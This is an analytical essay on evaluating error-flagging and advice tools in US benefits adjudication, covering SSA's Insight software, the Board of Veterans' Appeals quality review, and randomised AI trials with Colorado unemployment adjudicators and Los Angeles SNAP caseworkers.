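Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015. When a user runs it on a decision, it first extracts the findings and reasons from the text. This is easier than for most legal writing because the five questions determine which findings must appear and in what order, and SSA's templates introduce each one in predictable words. Insight then retrieves data about the claimant, such as the date of birth, from SSA's case systems. Finally, it applies fixed rules and statistical models to the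 combined information and raises flags. SSA's legal experts labelled past decisions to train the models.

Most of the flags concern findings that contradict each other or departures from SSA policy. Glaze and colleagues report that the appeals office found nearly all errors in hearing decisions to be inadvertent. Judges and writers took shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. If that's right, these errors are well suited to a critic, because people often recognise their own slips once they are pointed out.

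Insight's inputs also limit what it can catch. It works from the decision and structured case data, not from the medical records, which can run to over 1,000 pages. It would probably not flag a decision that rests on a misreading of a specialist's report but is otherwise consistent and complete, or an error outside its roughly 30 categories.

Besides raising flags, Insight links to SSA policies, calculates figures such as the claimant's age at the start and end of the relevant period, and fills in much of the form analysts use to write up a case. These features may save time even if the flags are useless, so the software as a whole is harder to evaluate as a critic.

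Decision writers can correct a draft that Insight flags, while appeals analysts can only recommend what to do about a decision already issued. By the end of 2018, SSA required decision writers to run Insight on fully favourable decisions, which give claimants everything they asked for. Its use was optional for appeals staff.

### The appeals office's two studies

In a pilot that began in January 2017, 46 analysts at the appeals office used Insight on 660 decisions. Most of those who gave feedback called the flags accurate and useful. SSA made the software available to the whole office in August, then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months.

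| Appeals office, first five months | Insight users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that adjudicators returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Average processing time | 4.7 days shorter | – |

Analysts used Insight 55 to 60% of the time and adjudicators about 25%. A return in the table means that an adjudicator sent an analyst's work back within the same office, not that a case was remanded. The return figures therefore reflect how well analysts reviewed decisions, not how good the decisions were.

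Analysts chose when to use Insight, so a gap this large could arise just because more careful analysts used it more often. Suppose the software has no effect, and careful analysts handle half of the cases and have 10% of them returned, while other analysts handle the rest and have 23% returned. If the careful analysts use Insight on 90% of their cases and the others on 25%, overall use is 57.5%. The return rate is then 12.8% for cases with Insight and 21.5% for cases without it, almost exactly what SSA found.

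That takes a lot of sorting, and a mixture of sorting and a real effect seems more likely. The office's return rate before Insight arrived would help to separate them, but the inspector general's report doesn't give it. At the reported level of use, the two groups together had a return rate of about 16%. If Insight caused the whole gap, we would expect the overall rate to have dropped by about five percentage points, from around 21.5%, whereas if sorting caused it, the rate should have been about 16% all along. Other changes in the office could also have moved the rate.

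The type of case is another possible explanation. As late as November 2018, staff were not using Insight on partially favourable decisions or on dismissals, in which a judge closes a case without deciding whether the claimant is disabled. A dismissal contains few medical findings, so there is less to get wrong. If SSA counted these cases as non-use, more dismissals alone could explain the non-users' lower average of 0.7 errors.

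The return rate also may not be an independent measure of quality. An adjudicator who ran Insight could see flags the analyst had never looked at, and might return the case because of them. Analysts who had used Insight would avoid some of these returns by dealing with the flags first, whether or not the flags mattered. The automatically completed form might also prevent returns for clerical mistakes. In a better test, experienced reviewers would have graded a random sample of the analysts' recommendations without knowing who had used the software.

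SSA calculated the 4.7-day time saving after filtering out the extra time associated with certain events, including actions that need two appeals judges, such as remands. If Insight's flags led analysts to recommend more remands, the time this added would not show up in the comparison. SSA may have had good reason for the adjustment, since cases that need two signatures take longer regardless of the software. But the 4.7-day figure does not measure Insight's full effect on processing time or how long claimants wait for a final decision.

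A second study examined two of Insight's roughly 30 types of flag. More than 86% of the flags of these two types were right, and Insight use was again associated with better work. This precision is respectable, but the two types may not be representative of the rest. For example, flags based on a simple comparison of dates should be more reliable than flags that require interpreting a judge's reasoning.

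The inspector general's account of the studies includes no estimate of recall, so we don't know what share of the errors in a decision Insight flagged. We can't infer this from the higher average number of errors that users found, because that average could have risen even if they found fewer errors of the kinds Insight doesn't flag, as long as they found enough additional errors of the kinds it does. SSA also didn't report how often analysts accepted false flags.

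SSA already had a way to estimate recall. Reviewers in the appeals office examine randomly selected favourable decisions before SSA pays the claimants. In the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, they examined 1.6% of favourable decisions. If some reviewers did this work without Insight, SSA could take the errors they found and count how many the software flags when run on the same decisions. The count would omit errors that the reviewers missed, but the estimate would be far better than none.

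### What users said about the flags

The inspector general also surveyed 633 employees who had access to Insight in the appeals office or at the hearings level. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it at least once.

| Answers from staff who had used Insight | Appeals office (204 people) | Hearings level (70 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags are accurate | 80% | 80% |
| Flags are useful | 76% | 69% |
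| Insight makes my work faster | 37% | 10% |
| It makes no difference to my speed | 32% | 46% |
| It makes my work slower | 7% | 23% |

Both groups were positive about the flags, but hearings staff were much less likely to say that Insight saved them time. One user suggested this was because most of the feedback arrived after the case was finished, and acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since correcting a real error in a draft should take longer than leaving it in, and may save months later if it prevents a remand.

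Just over half of the people surveyed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on Insight. In the appeals office, 79% of users who replied said they ran it in all or most of their cases. Asking whether flags are accurate also can't measure precision, because people answer yes or no about the software in general and might reasonably say yes even if a quarter of the flags were wrong.

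The written comments were more critical. Seventy-one said the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, while 67 praised the program as useful. Forty-nine said the flags were not material, and 34 said Insight added nothing to the review. Some people made more than one kind of comment, so these numbers overlap.

The complaint about immaterial flags is separate from the one about accuracy, because a flag can correctly identify an inconsistency that has no bearing on whether the claimant is disabled. High precision does little to solve this problem, as the cost rule from OpenAI's code reviewer implies. Appeals analysts are especially likely to run into it, because a harmless slip that a writer could correct in seconds would rarely justify sending a case back.

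One user had found a few legal errors in a decision for which Insight had flagged nothing. Another reported what appears to be a false flag on the assessment of what a claimant could still do despite their impairments, even though the decision followed the appeals office's own feedback. These are single anecdotes, but the first shows that at least one reviewer kept checking when the software flagged nothing. Another user said that Insight had flagged issues he had missed.

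Staff in the appeals office had written and checked the policy links behind Insight's flags, but SSA's policy department had not reviewed the flags themselves. Disability policy leaves room for interpretation, so the two could disagree about whether a flag was correct. The 86% precision figure therefore depends on whose interpretation the evaluators used. The inspector general recommended that the policy department review the flags, and SSA agreed.

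User feedback did not reliably identify bad flags either. Insight let people report problems, but SSA described the rate of feedback as "fairly minimal", and 97 of the 274 users thought there was no way to submit it. SSA said it would also explain each flag's meaning and limits more clearly. That might reduce confusion about accuracy, but reading the explanation of an irrelevant flag would still take time.

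### Why nobody could tell whether remands fell

SSA's 2017 plan for reducing the hearings backlog said that Insight should also improve draft decisions, so that the Appeals Council would remand fewer of them. The inspector general tried to find out whether this had happened but could not.

The main reason was that SSA hadn't collected the necessary data. It introduced Insight at five hearing sites in September 2017 and extended it to all hearing offices a year later. Between April and August 2018 it recorded 6,636 uses, counting repeated runs on the same draft separately, and it tracked which flags came up most often. But it did not compare the quality of decisions written with and without Insight, and it produced no reports on whether remands were falling.

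The gradual rollout would have suited such a comparison, because SSA could have tracked remands at the first five sites and at offices still waiting, before and after the software arrived. Since whole offices started at different times, the result would have depended less on which individuals liked the software. The five sites may still have differed from the rest, and SSA would have had to wait for results. Claimants have 60 days to appeal, and the council then takes time to decide, so many remands of decisions written in 2018 would have come after the inspector general finished collecting evidence that November.

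SSA's initial requirement to use Insight would also barely affect the total number of remands, even if it greatly improved the decisions it covered. It applied only to fully favourable decisions. Claimants who have won everything seldom have a reason to appeal, so few of these decisions reach the council except through SSA's own checks. Most of any effect would have to come from unfavourable decisions, for which SSA planned to require Insight later.

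In February 2019, SSA told the inspector general that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands, because many factors determine whether the appeals office remands a case. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2017 plan, which SSA had not updated, but it is true. New evidence can lead to a remand even when the original decision was careful. Glaze and colleagues point out that remand rates also vary with who reviews the case, and federal courts differ in how often they send cases back.

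Remands can still be a useful measure. The other factors add noise, but a comparison of enough similar offices could reveal an average effect. SSA's reply is a good reason not to promise a particular reduction, but it is still worth checking whether remands fall.

A harder problem is that Insight could both lower and raise the remand rate. Better drafts should give the council fewer errors to find, while better review should help it find more of those that remain. Suppose 20% of the decisions reaching the council contain an error serious enough for a remand, and analysts catch 60% of them, so the council remands 12% of cases. Insight then helps drafters cut the share with serious errors to 16%, and helps analysts catch 75% of them. The council still remands 12%, even though serious errors have fallen by a fifth and the number that slip through has halved.

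An evaluation would therefore have to separate the use of Insight in drafting decisions from its use in reviewing appeals. SSA could compare decisions drafted with and without Insight while keeping the method of appeals review constant, for instance by having the same group of analysts review both sets without the software.

Using one critic at both levels also means that the errors it misses make up a larger share of those that reach the second level. For example, a set of drafts might contain 100 errors, of which Insight flags 50. If writers fix 40 of those and none of the others, 60 errors remain, and Insight can flag only 10 of them. Its recall falls from 50% on the drafts to about 17% when an analyst runs it on the finished decisions, because writers have already fixed most of the errors it can find.

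A decision with no flags could then badly mislead an analyst who learned to trust Insight on decisions written without it. An error is still somewhat less likely when Insight raises no flag, but the lack of a flag is much weaker evidence about the errors that remain. SSA could limit this danger by telling analysts whether the writer had already run Insight, or by giving the appeals office different checks. The risk grows if writers use Insight on unfavourable decisions, because most of the decisions that claimants appeal are unfavourable.

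### Insight since 2019

After the audit, SSA agreed to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals and to decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it. The agency planned to count how often users changed decisions in response to flags and to compare decisions written with and without the software. The inspector general said SSA would also need to track remands.

In 2022, Glaze and colleagues mentioned internal SSA studies that associated Insight with more correction of problems during drafting, better recognition of them on appeal, and more efficient work. They gave no figures, and the people who chose to use Insight may have differed from those who didn't. They also acknowledged that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and remand rates had been limited. Because Glaze created the software and his co-author Gerald Ray had been a senior official in the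 appeals office that developed it, they had good reason to cite a measured fall in remands if they knew of one.

SSA continued to use Insight. In its inventory of AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) described it as software that alerts hearings and appeals staff in real time to possible quality problems. Later that year, Senator Ron Wyden asked several agencies how they used AI, and SSA listed Insight among its systems for supporting disability decisions, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). That report, published in April 2025, also describes Insight as in use at both the hearings and appeals levels.

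Evidence of Insight's status after that is less direct. The Social Security Administration's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* links to a list of the agency's current and planned AI systems. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a reconstruction of the government's 2025 data, counts 33 reported systems at SSA, including nine labelled "high-impact", which the agency must test and monitor. The inventory gives only totals for each agency, so it doesn't show whether Insight is among the 33 or has the high-impact label. Insight has probably remained in use.

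The National Academy of Social Insurance also reports no measured effect on remands. Its description of Insight draws on the 2019 audit and on academic work from 2020 and 2021. A later internal study may exist, but the main published evidence for Insight is still the comparison from the appeals office's first five months.

People may use the software differently now than they did in those months. According to the academy's report, overreliance may be a minor concern while staff are still testing a new tool but become more serious as they get used to it, and people under pressure from a backlog could be especially tempted to defer. Staff might instead have tired of immaterial flags and started to ignore them. The 2017 figures can't show whether either happened.

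SSA tells users that Insight's output is only a starting point and that they are responsible for checking it. The interface includes a similar reminder. These warnings are sensible, but the students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment also knew that their alerts could be wrong, and many still followed them. SSA could test its own staff by occasionally giving them training cases that contain an error Insight doesn't flag and checking whether they find it.

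The agency is extending the approach to other software. In October 2024 it began a project with $1.98 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to improve its National Case Processing System and IMAGEN, a tool that helps state examiners find relevant evidence in medical records. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* says the project should flag potential issues in the reasons for decisions, give adjudicators feedback as they work, and make decisions more accurate. A critic that could use the medical evidence might catch errors that Insight can't, such as a decision that overlooks a test result. But its flags would be harder to check than a mismatched date of birth, because the reviewer might have to read much of the file to decide whether they were right.

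## Whether checking drafts lowers reversal rates: the Board of Veterans' Appeals

SSA hoped that Insight would reduce remands but never measured whether it did. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for US veterans' benefits, had staff lawyers check some of its draft decisions for legal errors. Because the Board picked the drafts at random, researchers could later estimate how the checks affected appeals and remands, and they found no appreciable effect.

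Reversals and remands are easy to misread, but they are attractive measures of decision quality because courts and agencies already record them, and people outside the office that made the decision often issue them. Each one also means a longer wait for the claimant and more work for the agency.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Higher bodies see only the cases that people appeal. Health insurance in the United States is an extreme example. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that cover many older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of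 those appealed.

Insurers overturned 9.6% of all denials, and nobody re-examined the 88% that went unappealed, so we can't conclude that they wrongly denied 82% of these requests. If an overturned denial counts as an error, the error rate could be between about 10%, if all the unappealed denials were right, and about 98%, if they were all wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would put the rate below 82%, but some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. An overturned denial may also have been reasonable when the insurer made it, if the doctor later sent a record that was missing from the original request.

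The Board's reported accuracy also differs from its record in court. Veterans who lose at the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court partly or fully remanded over 80% of the cases appealed to it in fiscal years 2019 to 2022, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Board reported accuracy of 91.9% in 2022 for cases under its newer appeals process. In *DAMA Chairman Luttrell During Oversight Hearing on Appealed Claims Decisions*, Luttrell asked how the Board's rate could be over 90% when the court kept catching the same mistakes.

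These numbers conflict less than they seem to. According to the Board, veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court remands 80% of those, it remands only about 6% of all Board decisions. That is compatible with a 92% accuracy rate if nearly every veteran with a flawed decision appeals. That assumption seems optimistic, although many of the veterans who didn't appeal had won and had no reason to.

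A critic can also change who appeals. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 denials, people appeal 100 of them, and a court remands 80. After the agency adopts a critic that catches some errors in drafts, people appeal only 60 denials, mostly strong cases, and the court remands 51. The remand rate among appeals rises from 80% to 85%, even though remands fall by more than a third. An evaluator should therefore count remands per decision issued as well as per appeal.

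Outcomes also depend on who hears the appeal. Claimants who lose at SSA can sue in federal district courts, which are grouped into regional circuits. Krent and Morris (2016), in *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*, found that remand rates in the Tenth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits were almost double those in the First and Fourth. The judges' social backgrounds explained little of the variation, and Krent and Morris attribute much of it to each circuit's legal culture.

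Gelbach and Marcus studied Social Security litigation for the Administrative Conference of the United States and found that circuit boundaries account for only some of the disparity in remand rates between district courts. After ruling out several other causes, they hypothesize that the quality of SSA's decisions varies, so some courts receive worse decisions than others. If they are right, a high remand rate may reflect a demanding court, a careless hearing office, or both. If an agency gave a critic to offices in one circuit and compared their remand rates with those in another, any difference might therefore come more from the courts than from the critic.

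Comparing one office before and after it adopts a critic avoids that problem but creates others, because claimants submit new evidence on appeal and courts change their interpretation of the law. The Board points out that a decision may be sent back even if it followed the law as it stood when the judge signed it.

Agencies can have their own staff count errors instead of relying on appeals, but then better checking lowers the accuracy they report. If 20 of 100 drafts contain an error, a lenient team that finds 8 reports 92% accuracy, and 12 flawed decisions go out. A stricter team that finds 15 reports 85% accuracy, and 5 go out. An agency that has promised Congress a high accuracy rate has reason to prefer the lenient team.

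### The Board's random checks

The Board began its quality review programme in 1998. Each year some 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases, mostly about disability compensation, and a disputed claim took an average of seven years to resolve. Experienced, full-time attorneys, rather than software, checked the judges' drafts. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The memorandum served as the critic's flag, and the judge was the reviewer.

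For *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) obtained the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had randomly selected 5 to 10% of drafts for review, which implies roughly 30,000 to 60,000 drafts. The review programme officially aimed to measure accuracy and reduce remands. The researchers compared later appeals and remands for the selected cases with those for the rest. They also interviewed officials and obtained internal records under freedom of information law.

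| | SSA's study of Insight | Study of the Board's quality review |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what raised flags | Software | Staff attorneys |
| How cases came to be checked | Analysts chose to use it | Random selection |
| Number of cases | About 50,000 | Nearly 600,000 |
| Main outcome | Work returned within the same office | Appeals, and remands by a court |
| Result | Fewer returns among users | No appreciable difference |

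The main doubt about SSA's figures is that careful analysts may have been keener to use the software. Random selection removes that doubt here. It also keeps most of the other variation in remand rates from biasing the comparison. Some judges on the veterans court may be stricter than others, and the law may change from year to year, but on average these differences affect reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally.

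Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise, so the lack of a measured effect is not just due to a small sample. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that rates of appeal and remand were indistinguishable between the two groups. The companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, also concludes that reviewed cases fared no better.

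Judges may have learned from the memoranda they received and written better decisions in cases that nobody reviewed. The comparison would miss this benefit because both groups would improve, leaving no gap between them. The court's later remand rate of over 80% gives little sign of widespread learning, but it counts only appealed cases, so such learning remains possible.

### Which errors counted

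When the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court remanded it nearly three-quarters of the time. According to Stanford News, the researchers found that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way, which let it report accuracy rates of 91 to 95% for over a decade.

The Board's definition of an error narrowed over time, partly for sensible reasons. GAO found in 2002 that the Board was counting defects, such as mistakes in a document's format, that would never lead a court to reverse or remand. Leaving out format defects would have raised its 2001 accuracy rate from 87% to 92%. By 2004 the Board counted only deficiencies that it expected to cause a reversal or remand, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*.

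That definition matches the goal of reducing remands on paper, but in practice the attorneys and the court applied very different standards. By 2023, when Curda testified, the Board told its attorneys to respect the judges' discretion and look only for "undebatable" errors. A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree on an error before a judge heard about it. But about three-quarters of the court's reasons for remand concerned "reasons or bases", the term in veterans law for the Board not adequately explaining its findings. Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable, so limiting the attorneys to undebatable errors excluded much of what the court objected to.

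The errors the attorneys did find also tended to be different. In cases under the newer appeals process from 2020 to 2022, the most common error, at 31%, was an improper remand, in which the Board needlessly sends a case back to the office that first decided it. This wastes the veteran's time, but the veteran can't appeal it to court because it isn't a final denial, so correcting it would do little to lower the court's remand rate. Failing to address an issue made up 14% of errors, and failing to address an argument for the claim 12%. Correcting these errors seems more likely to prevent a remand by the court.

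Under such a standard, the checks could do little to lower remand rates. The reported accuracy of 91 to 95% means that the attorneys found errors in only 5 to 9% of drafts. Suppose they flag 7%, and the court would remand 90% of these on appeal if nobody corrected them. If judges fix every flagged error, these decisions become as good as the ones that passed, but the court would still remand about 75% of them. If veterans appeal flagged and unflagged decisions equally often, the remand rate for all reviewed decisions falls by 7% of 15 percentage points, or about 1 point. An effect that small is difficult to detect.

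The attorneys' recall is harder to estimate, because nobody examined the unappealed decisions for missed errors. If attorneys flag 7 of 100 drafts, veterans appeal 7 of the other 93, and the court remands 5 of those, then the attorneys caught at most 7 of 12 errors, or 58%, counting each remand as an error. If the 86 unappealed decisions contained errors half as often as the appealed ones, they would add about 31 errors, and recall would fall to about 16%. The appeal rate in this example comes from later years and the other figures are invented, but the example shows how much the recall estimate depends on the error rate in unappealed decisions.

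Ho and colleagues think the programme failed because its two goals conflicted. Each error the attorneys flagged lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so a stricter check would have made the Board look less competent. The researchers say, based on internal records, that the failure was ["likely by design"]. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers.

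The randomised comparison shows that the checks had no appreciable effect, but the evidence for this explanation comes from documents and interviews. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the quality review office, so he knew how it worked but also had a personal stake in the explanation. He told Stanford News that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. His account is consistent with the court continuing to send back decisions that the office had cleared, but a well-intentioned team afraid of interfering with judges might have produced the same pattern.

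Another possibility is that judges ignored the memoranda. They were free to, and Curda reports that the Board didn't track whether they corrected the errors. More recent data suggest that they rarely objected. GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* cites the Board's own figure that judges rejected 0.35% of quality review feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. That figure comes from years after the study period, and a judge who accepts feedback may not fix the draft well. Still, if judges behaved similarly before, the share of flagged errors they corrected (*a*) was close to 1, and the checks didn't reduce remands because recall (*r*) was too low on the errors that mattered to the court.

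### Objections to counting remands

The Board argues that remands are a poor measure of its work. Its officials told GAO that the law doesn't define "reasons or bases", which gives the court broad discretion to send cases back. Most remands come from agreements between the veteran's representative and the government's lawyers, often without a judge examining the case. The court reverses outright only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

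The Board's argument is partly fair. A lawyer who can get a case reopened by pointing to a thin explanation has good reason to try, and the government may agree in order to avoid a long dispute. But court officials told GAO that when the government agrees to a remand, it generally acknowledges a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The small number of reversals is also weaker evidence than the Board implies, because the court reverses only findings that are "clearly erroneous", and a badly reasoned decision may not meet that test.

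These objections also weaken the evidence from the raw remand rate more than the evidence from the experiment. If the court remands too readily, it does so for reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. Excessive remands could hide a small benefit, but they wouldn't by themselves make a useful programme look ineffective.

According to Ridgway (2018), years of data from the court and the Board indicate that remands for better explanations lead neither to more favourable outcomes for the veterans concerned nor to useful changes in the system. If so, a programme that prevented these remands might not increase the number of correct final decisions by the Board. However, the attorneys may also have corrected errors that mattered to veterans but seldom led to an appeal, such as a confusing letter, and a study of appeals and remands would not capture that benefit.

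Remands would be worth preventing even if Ridgway is right. The Board has to give priority to cases that the court returns, and they made up almost 14% of its workload in 2022. Each remand delays an answer for the veteran who appealed and for others in the queue.

The Board has changed parts of the programme since GAO criticised it. According to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), judges must now state within 10 days whether they will correct a flagged error, and they receive monthly reports on their decisions that the court has remanded. The Board also renamed its "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate", which describes the measure better. As of March 2025, it had hired a consultant but did not yet have a full plan for studying why remands happen. The court still returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization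 Act* (2026).

### What software would have to do differently

The study found no benefit for the small sample of drafts that the Board's attorneys checked. Software could check all of the roughly 100,000 decisions the Board now issues each year. If it raised the same flags as the attorneys, it would catch more of the same errors, but there is no reason to expect the remand rate to fall noticeably.

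An agency buying an AI critic could easily repeat the Board's mistake. Undebatable errors, such as a wrong date or a missing finding, are the easiest for software to flag precisely, and reviewers readily accept such flags. A critic that flagged only these errors would look excellent in a trial that measured only precision and acceptance. The Board's recent figures show that its human flaggers were overridden at a rate that would be low for almost any software.

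To reduce remands, a critic would have to flag problems that are more open to debate, such as a decision that rejects a doctor's opinion without explaining why. Today's language models can read a decision and its evidence closely enough to attempt this. But many of the flags would be matters of judgement, so judges would override more of them and spend longer on each.

If the court mostly objects to thin explanations, a critic could lower the remand rate by prompting judges to write fuller ones, without changing which veterans win. A wrongful denial with a polished explanation might also be harder to overturn than one with an obvious gap. An agency could test for this by having experienced judges decide a random sample of finished cases again without seeing the original outcome.

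Whoever sets the critic's flagging threshold should not also be responsible for an accuracy rate based on those flags, because an agency could then improve its published record by making the software less sensitive. It would be safer to set the critic to flag liberally during drafting and have a separate team estimate accuracy from a blind sample.

An agency could also copy the best part of the Board's programme, its random selection, by running the critic on all drafts and showing the flags for a random half. If a court normally remands 6.4% of all decisions issued, about 9,000 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5.4%. The Board issues about 18,000 decisions in a little over two months, though it would have to wait much longer for the appeals.

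## Unemployment and food-assistance casework: two randomised experiments

The Board of Veterans' Appeals picked drafts at random for its own purposes, and researchers used this random selection years later. In Colorado and Los Angeles, researchers planned randomised experiments with benefits staff from the start. The Colorado software suggests questions for an adjudicator to ask, and the Los Angeles chatbot suggests answers. Neither tool is a critic, because neither flags errors in work someone has already done. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people rely on AI than about how they respond to its criticism.

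### Drafting questions in Colorado

Unemployment insurance supports people who lose a job through no fault of their own. If a worker and an employer disagree about why the job ended, a state adjudicator sends one or both of them follow-up questions. This stage, called fact-finding, can take weeks. If the questions miss something important, the adjudicator may need another round or reach the wrong decision.

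In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe and test a tool for this stage that Magesh worked on with Colorado's labor department. The tool uses two language models. The first reads the claim and the employer's response and proposes topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics and can add instructions. The second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Claims data could not leave the department's systems, so the researchers adapted a small open model, Llama 3 8B, using past questions from experienced adjudicators. Today's models are far more capable and would probably write better drafts.

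Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 real claims from people who had quit their jobs. The department had already decided these claims, and none of the eight had worked on them. Each adjudicator used the tool every other week, starting at random with or without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts in total.

Six quality assurance staff and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. The pairs also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the department had originally sent. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons without knowing who or what had written each draft.

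The tool had no measurable effect on average quality or speed. In 750 comparisons, the quality staff preferred assisted and unassisted drafts at similar rates. Assisted drafts took 4 seconds less on average, a difference well within chance variation (p = 0.8). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly half a minute to a minute, so a saving of more than about a minute per draft is unlikely. Adjudicators said the tool sped up easy claims, but on complicated ones they lost the time again by editing. They also asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it, which means a little more work for claimants and employers.

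Alternating weeks with and without the tool may have hidden some of its benefit. An adjudicator who picked up a good question from the tool one week could ask it again the next, which would improve the unassisted drafts too.

Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and rewrote almost all of it only 1% of the time. The quality staff strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues therefore see little sign that adjudicators trusted the tool too much or too little. That conclusion is reasonable for the drafts as a whole, but an adjudicator could improve the wording of every question without noticing that one was missing. The trial didn't measure what happened when the model left out an important topic, which is the closest equivalent here to an unflagged error.

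The paper's most hopeful finding concerns two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them identify topics they might have missed. Quality staff rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool could make decisions depend less on who handles a claim, and that it may particularly help less experienced staff. But the evidence comes from two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by their answers to a survey after they had used the tool, not by experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would be a much better test.

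### Why the tool looked better than it was

Without the unassisted group, the trial would have looked like a success.

| Drafts compared | First preferred | Second preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone vs questions originally sent | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Unassisted trial adjudicators vs questions originally sent | 56% | 26% | 105 |

The model's unedited drafts were better than the questions the department had actually sent, although with only 90 comparisons the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Adjudicators in the trial who worked without the tool improved on the old questions by at least as much. If the department had given the tool to these eight adjudicators and compared their work with past files, it would have credited the tool with an improvement they could make without it.

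Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators volunteered or were chosen by their managers, so they may have been better than average. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software showed them all the relevant information in one place. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. The trial can't separate these explanations, but all three would improve assisted and unassisted drafts alike, so they affect a comparison with past files but not the comparison between the two groups.

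User satisfaction was also misleading. All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it saved them time. They may have valued something the trial didn't measure, since editing a draft can be less tedious than writing one. But their approval did not indicate whether the work got faster or better, and the same caution applies to the favourable survey answers about SSA's Insight software.

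The tool could still help a department under strain. Magesh and colleagues argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, so it should improve on what rushed or inexperienced staff produce. The comparison with past questions gives this some support, because adjudicators wrote those questions under normal pressure. However, rushed staff might edit the model's drafts less, and the quality staff thought editing improved the drafts. Only a trial during normal work could settle whether the tool helps in practice.

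Publicity about such tools often leaves out these distinctions. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* reports that the project won a national award, partly for its commitment to evaluation. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the work, suggests that "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" could help other states. The trial found no time saving and didn't measure how long decisions took.

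Officials in Ohio say that AI has cut the time adjudicators spend researching policy, which used to involve a 470-page manual (StateTech, *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews*, 2026). The claim is plausible, but research time would also fall if adjudicators stopped checking the manual, so a department needs to measure the quality of decisions as well.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe many state experiments with AI in benefits work. They argue that due process requires rigorous evaluation, and find it sorely lacking. One of their examples is a fraud detection system in Michigan that accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong about 93% of them.

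### Right and wrong suggestions in Los Angeles

The Colorado trial measured the average effect of one tool. An experiment in Los Angeles controlled when the AI was wrong, so it could measure the effects of good and bad advice separately.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants get help from caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, who advise on a dozen or more programmes but don't decide claims. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of these caseworkers a 45-question multiple-choice test on SNAP rules in California. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers based the questions on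 mistakes that government agencies often make, and at least two experts checked each answer.

Thirty-one caseworkers took the test unaided. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question, which appeared gradually on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with OpenAI models. Experts helped them select the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong suggestion. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from 0 to 21, so each caseworker's chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate. They asked all participants not to look anything up.

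Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25%. Chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, to 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots, at 53 to 73%, raised scores by 8 points. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with chatbot suggestions and 38 without.

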